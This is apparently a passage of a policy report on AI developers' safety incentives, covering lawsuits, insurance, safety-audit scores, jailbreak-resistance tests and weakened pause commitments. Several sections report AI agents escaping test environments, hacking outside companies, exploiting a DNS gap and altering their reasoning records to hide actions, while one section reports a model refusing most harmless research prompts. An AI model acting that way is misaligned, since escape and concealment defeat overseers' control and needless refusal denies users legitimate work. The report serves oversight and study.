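The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it names. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If each counted as one violation, the penalties for 80 would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If a court instead counted one violation for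 each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion.

A claim that a company misled people about its safety is also harder to bring against a developer that promises little, and a developer that keeps poor records has fewer incidents to admit. The nuisance claim avoids the first problem because it concerns the danger itself.

Other suits concern harm to users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes ten counts against the company, including two for negligence and two for product liability. If courts treat ChatGPT as a product, plaintiffs may be able to win by showing that it was defective, without proving that OpenAI was careless. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought several private suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding.

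Negligence law could put particular pressure on laggards. Courts often ask what a reasonable company in the same business would have done, so once the leaders all use a technique, a developer that skips it is easier to find negligent. The same test gives weak protection when the whole industry neglects a danger. Negligence law also has little effect on an overseas developer with no assets that the court can reach.

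Tsoy finds that who is liable can matter less than how much liability there is. If a law only moves some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody changes how much they spend on safety. New liability increases the reward for preventing accidents but also reduces profits. The first effect is larger if safety training can prevent most accidents.

### Why insurers offer little reward

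An insurer could charge careful developers lower premiums and refuse to cover reckless ones. But it would need to know how much each safeguard reduces expected claims, and EconoFact reports that insurers lack reliable data on large AI losses.

Many insurers are excluding AI risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that remove generative AI from commercial liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports finding 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no replacement cover from state-licensed insurers.

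Insurance clauses that exclude AI mainly affect businesses that use it. A business without cover has to pay for its own accidents, so it has more reason to buy a safer model. But a clause that excludes all generative AI applies however careful the developer was, and it doesn't help outsiders who are harmed and can't make anyone pay.

Developers also have trouble buying insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Either amount was far less than OpenAI might need for the multibillion-dollar claims it faced. The company considered using investors' money to set up its own insurer. Under such an arrangement, the developer still pays for accidents, but no outside insurer has a reason to inspect its work.

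In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, Anthropic warned that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any leading AI developer could hurt the company. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the filing is weak evidence of how Anthropic makes decisions. But if one developer's accident damages the whole industry's reputation, its rivals share the harm, and the careless developer has less reason to prevent accidents.

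### Harms larger than the company

Even a perfect court can't take more from a company than the company has. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an expected $50 billion of damage, so it is well worth doing. A leading developer with $500 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the programme saves it an expected 0.5% of its assets, or $2.5 billion, and it pays for the programme. A lagging developer with $10 billion in assets would save only $50 million, so it skips the programme. If the programme cost $5 billion, the leader would skip it too.

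Higher damages would change nothing, because both companies would already lose everything. But both could pay in full for a $5 billion accident, so the same cut in risk would be worth $25 million to each. Liability can therefore give a laggard as strong a reason as a leader has to prevent ordinary accidents, but a much weaker reason to prevent the largest ones.

Insurance would help only up to the policy limit. In this example, $300 million of cover would add just $1.5 million to the programme's value, and the insurer would keep that saving unless it lowered the premium.

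Courts could get around the limit by making companies pay for dangerous conduct before it leads to a disaster. California's demand for OpenAI's profits would work somewhat like this, since the sum would depend on what the company gained rather than on the damage to Hugging Face. A laggard that is losing money would have few profits to give up, so a court order to change its practices would probably matter more.

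## Audits that compare developers' safety practices

Developers that are short of time or money may neglect work that protects outsiders first if customers, insurers and courts give them little reason to do it. Researchers have looked for differences between developers by grading what companies publish about safety and by giving several companies' models the same harmful requests.

### Grades for nine companies

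The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering only the domains within their expertise and deciding how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

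| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | No |
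| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | No |

The two domains missing from the table are governance and information sharing. Of the six domains, existential safety is the closest to alignment. It covers a company's plans and research for controlling future systems, and how it monitors models used inside the company. No company did well in this domain, and only the top three scored above an F.

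Since the previous edition in December 2025, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta's grade rose only from D to D+, and Meta moved up partly because xAI and Z.ai dropped. Small movements like these may not reflect a change in practice, because the Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, a new reviewer joined the panel, and for the first time xAI did not answer the survey.

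The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering can also raise a score, because it gives reviewers more evidence and because taking part is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator measures agreement with campaigners as much as safety work, because it is based on whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

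The current harms domain depends least on what companies choose to disclose, since it relies heavily on outside benchmarks and reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba, the Chinese developers of the GLM and Qwen models, got a C- in this domain, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. They both got an F in risk assessment, which covers companies' own tests for dangerous abilities and their use of outside testers. Much of the gap between these two companies and the leaders therefore comes from tests that they either didn't run or didn't publish. Mistral, a French company, did poorly on the benchmarks, and reviewers criticised Elon Musk's company xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images, including of minors. A lack of disclosure can't explain the results for Mistral or xAI.

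### Who publishes tests for weapons and hacking

The Index lists what each company published about its flagship model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published results in both areas, though xAI's were much less detailed and included no risk level for the model. The Institute found no such results for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a test of finding security flaws in real software, but it presented the score as evidence of the model's ability, not as part of a risk assessment.

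A larger count also found that Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model, and nine had one by the day of launch. The companies may have run tests privately. The study also has no Western comparison group, and it includes models from years when few developers anywhere published such tests.

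### Grades for written promises

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models and responding if they become dangerous. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, graded the frameworks of 12 companies. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The four equally weighted groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

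| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median and 20 points more than Anthropic's.

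The strongest practices are spread across different companies. Amazon scored highest on securing its models against theft, at 74%, because it devoted nearly three pages to details such as its encryption standards. Naver, a South Korean company with one of the lowest overall scores, got 90% for stating how often it would test (every three months, or whenever performance grows sixfold). G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, got 90% for setting up a committee of managers responsible for AI risk, a measure on which no other company scored above 25%.

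The gap was widest in governance, where the combined framework would score 75% and the median was 20%. Naming a risk officer or setting up a committee requires no research breakthrough and doesn't make a model more expensive to run, so the alignment tax doesn't explain well why companies leave these measures out. A company may avoid them because they would give somebody the power to delay a release.

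The scores show only a loose connection between being behind and promising less. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest and three companies with much less capable models scored lowest, but G42 scored higher than Google DeepMind. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's score may partly reflect inside knowledge of what SaferAI looks for. The score also suggests that a smaller developer can produce a comparatively strong framework with help.

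The grades leave out companies that published no framework. Six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), pledged to publish one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul pledge. The grades are also out of date for Anthropic, which replaced its framework in February 2026 with a version that weakened its commitment to pause development.

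### The same harmful requests to different models

Testing models directly doesn't depend on what companies disclose. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compared how well four companies' models resisted attempts to get around their safeguards. The researchers, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, asked the models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They tried 1,000 attacks that a program had assembled at random and 500 designed by experts, and counted an attack as a broad success if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field.

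| Model | Broad successes among 1,000 random attacks | Broad successes among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 |

Timm and colleagues write that developers could have prevented these failures with methods that other companies have publicly described and already use in their products. This is close to direct evidence that developers didn't use a working technique, or used it badly. Google is one of the richest companies in the world and has some of the most capable models, so neither a lack of money nor being far behind can explain its result. The test covers only fixed attacks of known kinds, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a model is secure.

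The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US federal standards agency NIST, has tested several Chinese models. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that the company's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around refusals. The US models used for comparison answered 8%.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious questions about hacking, even when testers used publicly known attacks. It was also better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting agent hijacking. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

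Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, makes the Kimi models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking either.

Newer Chinese models usually refuse direct requests for harmful help. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every such request but still had a publicly known weakness from the previous version. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro helped with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers used a simple attack. The developers have evidently trained their models to refuse, but they have done much less to make those refusals withstand deliberate attacks.

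Lagging developers also differ from one another. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open-source models, includes a test of four models on 194 malicious requests to AI agents. GLM-5.2 fully refused 71.6% of them, Kimi K3 69.6%, DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash 58.8% and K2-Horizon 58.2%. GLM-5.2 refused only four more requests than Kimi K3, but about 25 more than V4-Flash. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test of seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking failed at almost the same rate, 33.1% and 33.6%, but Grok averaged 127 severe failures per run, compared with 70 for Kimi.

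A comparison of safeguards needs to count the harmless requests a model refuses as well as the harmful ones it answers. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave several models the same prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of them, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% and DeepSeek R1 refused none. But Opus also refused 91.7% of the harmless prompts, so it hardly distinguished between harmless and risky research. Refusal rates can also depend on how a test frames its prompts. One alternative framing raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6% to 86.7%.

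### Two techniques, developer by developer

Filters that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content are the easier of two techniques to trace. Anthropic uses them and has published their design, running costs and error rates. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which covers the model's testing and safeguards, describes a similar system in which a fast classifier looks for biology-related content and a second model examines what it finds. CAISI provides some outside confirmation for both companies, because it tested the abilities of versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with such safeguards switched off.

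The evidence is less clear for Google, Meta and xAI. Google's framework lists safeguards that it "may include" once a model crosses a danger threshold, and Google judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its threshold for weapons. Google's weak result in the FAR.AI test could therefore follow from its own rules. Meta judged that its Muse Spark model would be high-risk for chemical and biological weapons without protection, and says its measures reduce the risk to moderate or lower. xAI said in its model card for Grok 4 that it filters requests about biological and chemical weapons. Timm and colleagues found ten broadly successful biology attacks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields. xAI may have strengthened its protection where it thought the danger was greatest.

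These tests don't show whether Z.ai and Moonshot filter requests on their own websites. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on government-controlled servers, where any filter on Z.ai's service would have had no effect. But FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service, and the attacks worked, so any filter on that service is weak.

The other technique, removing dangerous biology text before training, is much harder to trace. In its model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025, OpenAI stated that it had removed hazardous biology from the training data using filters first built for GPT-4o. Anthropic published an experiment with similar filtering the same month. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code, so cost and secrecy are not serious obstacles to trying the technique.

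Whether most other developers filter dangerous text out of their training data is unknown. None of the Index's 37 indicators covers filtering, and a company that does it has little reason to tell customers. Outside tests could help, since a model that wasn't trained on the dangerous text should give wrong answers even after someone has removed its refusals. CAISI's biology test can't settle the question because it measured whether models answered and how much detail they gave, not whether the answers were correct.

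This gap in the evidence matters most for open-weight models because filtering the training data, unlike a separate request filter, still protects them after release. Several leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies that publish little about safety.

### Do the companies that are behind do less?

The three highest-scoring companies in the Index also have the three most capable models. They average 2.32, while the other six average 0.75. The Index started from a public ranking of model capability, and the Institute kept DeepSeek although it had no top-ten model at the time. dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month lag for DeepSeek. CAISI found GLM-5.2, from June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts Z.ai about six months behind. Z.ai also has a higher safety score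 than DeepSeek.

The pattern has exceptions. Google's models are among the best, but their safeguards failed a test that Anthropic's and OpenAI's passed. GLM-5.2 refused slightly more malicious agent requests than Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 is better at hacking. With only nine companies, a few unusual ones can create or hide a pattern. The Index leaves out most developers that are far behind, so it can't show whether safety work keeps declining the further behind a developer is.

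Lagging developers differ more from the leaders on some kinds of safety work than on others. Nearly all of the recent models, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, refuse most direct requests for serious harm. Training a model to refuse is cheap, and refusing an obvious request protects a company from embarrassing headlines. The differences are much larger for refusals that hold up under attack, tests published before release, and research on controlling future systems. This fits the prediction that laggards will copy safety work that is cheap or visible and leave out work that mainly protects third parties. It doesn't show that competition is the cause, since several other explanations predict much the same pattern.

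### Other reasons for a low score

A lack of money may keep some small developers from building strong safeguards, but it can't explain how the companies rank. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, so the fixed costs of building and testing a filter take up a larger share of its budget than they would at a bigger company. But Z.ai scored higher than xAI, which has raised tens of billions of dollars, and Google could easily afford to do what Anthropic does.

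Open release creates a different problem for these comparisons. CAISI tested the Chinese models without additional filters, as someone who downloaded them would run them, and the US models with their developers' filters switched on. This fairly compares what a criminal could use, but as a measure of effort it penalises open-weight developers for lacking a safeguard they can't impose on downloaded models. Those developers did, however, choose to release their models openly. Hall says in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of Chinese open models exposes the limits of safeguards that developers control.

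National rules affect what companies test and whom they tell. Chinese law requires AI services to register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment before launch, so a company may give regulators results that it never publishes. The Institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules to reduce unfair comparisons. According to the summary, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the most extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, so the required assessments may not cover them either. Location also doesn't explain why Mistral came last, since it is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most places.

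A less dangerous model may also need less protection. Most safety frameworks require stronger safeguards only once a model crosses a threshold. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best US models did so in six or seven. In another test, it never achieved the most serious kind of software attack in 41 tasks, while the best models averaged 20. The developer of such a model could honestly conclude that it doesn't yet need the safeguards Anthropic needs.

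Checking this explanation requires comparing a laggard with a leader whose model was equally capable. Anthropic first required its weapons filters in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make such weapons. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is roughly as capable as a leading model from seven months later, so it is probably more capable than Claude Opus 4, yet it answers sensitive biology questions much more readily than current US models. Z.ai might believe that Anthropic was too cautious, but it hasn't published a biology assessment that would let anyone judge.

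### Documents and practice

Most of the grades depend on what companies write about themselves. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this underrates companies with good internal practices but vague frameworks, and overrates companies that make detailed promises and break them. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Its draft framework had also set specific limits on dangerous abilities, but Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded them, and the final version left them out.

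An audit's choice of evidence can change a company's rank. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch also considered research and other evidence, and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. In 2022, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown dangers, but Stelling and colleagues gave it no credit for this work because its framework didn't promise to continue it.

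The Index uses more kinds of evidence, but the Institute says it can't verify companies' claims. OpenAI scored highest for risk assessment because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, the month the Index came out, and a grade for the number of tests would not have revealed that OpenAI's test environment was insecure.

The reviewers also noticed that OpenAI was the only one of the nine companies to say how its outside tests related to internal use. It disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only after employees had been using the model widely for some time. The reviewers could therefore criticise OpenAI's timing, but they could not tell whether the other eight companies did any better.

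## Records of developers' decisions under competitive pressure

An audit can show that a developer left out a safeguard without showing why. Companies sometimes give their reasons in policies, announcements and accident reports. For a few decisions, these documents are detailed enough to check whether rivals influenced the choice.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. According to Firstpost, it required Anthropic to pause or delay training more advanced models if a model's abilities outran those safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet.

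Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from the standard it thinks the whole industry should meet. Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard alone. Its own plans include keeping its filters for weapons-related requests at least as strong as the first Constitutional Classifiers. The much stricter industry standard would require a developer whose AI could automate research to make a strong argument that even a leading state's agents could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model was unlikely to cause one by itself.

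Anthropic therefore kept the protections it already used. It withdrew a promise to stop and wait for protections that mostly don't exist yet.

The policy's stated reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, so the change rested on a forecast about rivals. Its comments to the press put more weight on present conditions. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who saw little sense in one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition"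 and a lack of effective regulation were behind the decision.

In a post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It could not determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials ended after more powerful models had arrived. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Some of the protections might also be impossible for one company to build. RAND describes its highest security level for AI models as "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it will require help from national security agencies.

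A developer with no rivals would face that last problem too, since promising to pause until it met an impossible standard would commit it to pausing indefinitely. But a long pause harms a developer much more when it has rivals, so it is hard to say how much of the decision was due to competition.

The same post includes evidence that competition did not stop Anthropic from adopting a technique it could build. The company began using its weapons filters in May 2025 without waiting for anyone else. It says it did so "at reasonable costs" and credits the policy with pushing it to develop the filters.

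Observers dispute whether version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on LessWrong, concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. A critic there replied that Anthropic employees had, on more than a dozen occasions, described the policy as binding. Mowshowitz, in the newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. The old promise did have an exception, in a footnote to the October 2024 version, where Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

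### How a rival's conduct changes a developer's obligations

Version 3.0 includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Most of these commitments concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has catastrophic risk under control. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
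- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against even one careless rival. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, and of Stafford and colleagues, a close rival often makes a race dangerous. A laggard could therefore release Anthropic from its duty to delay by getting close without showing that its systems are safe. But rivals that publish convincing evidence of their safety work can oblige Anthropic to keep up with them.

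The policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to cite competitors as a reason to proceed. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must all approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish how its protections compare with its competitors'. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps the appendix.

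Other developers had already tied their safeguards to what rivals do.

| Framework | Operative words or rule | Effect of a less careful rival |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | The duty to delay lapses unless Anthropic has a significant lead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "we may adjust our requirements" | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
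| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Google DeepMind may leave its own measures unused |
| Meta, February 2025 | "uniquely enable" | A dangerous model from a rival can make Meta's model count as adding less danger |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | None, because the limit is a fixed number |

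A fixed number does not guarantee strong protection, and Grok 4.5 did worse than the other companies' models in FAR.AI's tests. Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest in the table because it sets no conditions on when the company may hold back.

OpenAI's clause has the clearest limits. To use it, the company must confirm what the rival did, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. If several developers all had this clause, the least careful of them could never use it, because none of the others would be less careful. The others could lower their standards only to just above its level. A collapse in standards would have to start with a developer outside the group, and standards could then fall nearly to that developer's level. A careless laggard couldn't trigger the clause until it released a system that OpenAI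 considered high-risk.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". However, a clause that weakens a commitment doesn't show that the company has used it. If OpenAI used its clause and followed its own rule, there would be public evidence, but Google DeepMind could use its clause without telling anyone.

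### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a newer model, o3. People familiar with the work blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation may make testing for known dangers more efficient, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

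Developers have released several models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labelling the release experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 six weeks after releasing the model.

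In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misalignment that the company's framework required. OpenAI treated the model as high-risk for hacking, but replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

Google and OpenAI defended themselves by saying that a rule did not apply to the model or release in question. Loose wording lets a company in a hurry skip a step without admitting to a breach. But a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. Only the Financial Times account, which relies on unnamed sources, directly links the haste to competition from rivals.

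### Models running without their usual safeguards

A developer may protect its public products well but its internal systems poorly. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, raised this at a press briefing in Washington on September 29, 2026. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan said models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought that running models with hacking safeguards off and without enough adversarial testing was potentially a factor in recent incidents, but did not name a specific incident.

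The companies' own accounts, which Gioino cites, support the general point. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and its report showed that its monitoring had missed the agents' behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude models had hacked three companies in tests that lacked the monitoring and classifiers that protect the models' public versions.

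北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, adds that Anthropic found its three escapes by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The escapes happened in tests with outside partners, where the network isolation was misconfigured. Two affected companies did not notice the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

These are among the clearest cases of developers leaving working techniques unused, and both developers were leaders in the field. Computing costs are a poor explanation, since Anthropic's newer classifiers add only about 1% to them. Turning off a model's refusals for a hacking test doesn't require turning off the monitoring or leaving a gap in the network. Neither company blamed competition, and they may have trusted the isolation to hold. Haste could have contributed, but so could a safety culture in which people treat a test as harmless because no customer is involved.

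Monitoring might not have solved the whole problem either. Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to hide what they had done by altering the written record of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

### Decisions to stop or wait

OpenAI halted development of its newest models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) reported that the resulting security upgrades were insufficient.

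The new escape happened on September 20. According to 北京商报, an agent searching for information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. If California is right that OpenAI took days to learn of the July attack, its monitoring improved greatly in two months.

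On September 25, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating the new models and running them with access to tools. ChatGPT stayed online, so the pause did not cut off revenue from existing products. OpenAI did lose research time, and it said it would abandon the affected training run and start a new one with more alignment measures. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That condition didn't depend on what rivals did. But lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down, so the pause is better evidence of how a developer behaves after public failures than before them.

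Anthropic also gave up speed after its own incidents. 北京商报 reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused training that it considered inessential. In October, it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that it had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Tests of web-browsing agents are less realistic without the live web, so Anthropic probably lost some information about what its models would do. It did not make the suspension depend on other companies doing the same.

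Anthropic made its most expensive decision in November, when it postponed the first stage of training for its next model until January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, to allow for work on security and alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no particular incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "substantial". He said that American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a lead of that length. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

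Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously react badly to the delay. But a single day's price can move for many reasons, particularly 11 days after a company goes public.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a smaller measure announced the same day. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. If Anthropic finished such a model every three months, its newest model would be unavailable for this research about 15% of the time. The research would slow by less than 15%, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

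In an older case, a developer's restraint did depend on its rivals. Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained in 2023 that it had begun to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk. Releasing the model earlier might have sped up the race, but that reason for waiting weakened as other companies caught up.

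### The September calls for a slower pace

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reports that in the summer of 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow development, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. On September 12, four industry leaders publicly backed a slower pace within nine hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay in the morning, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening.

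*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. By 2026, Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

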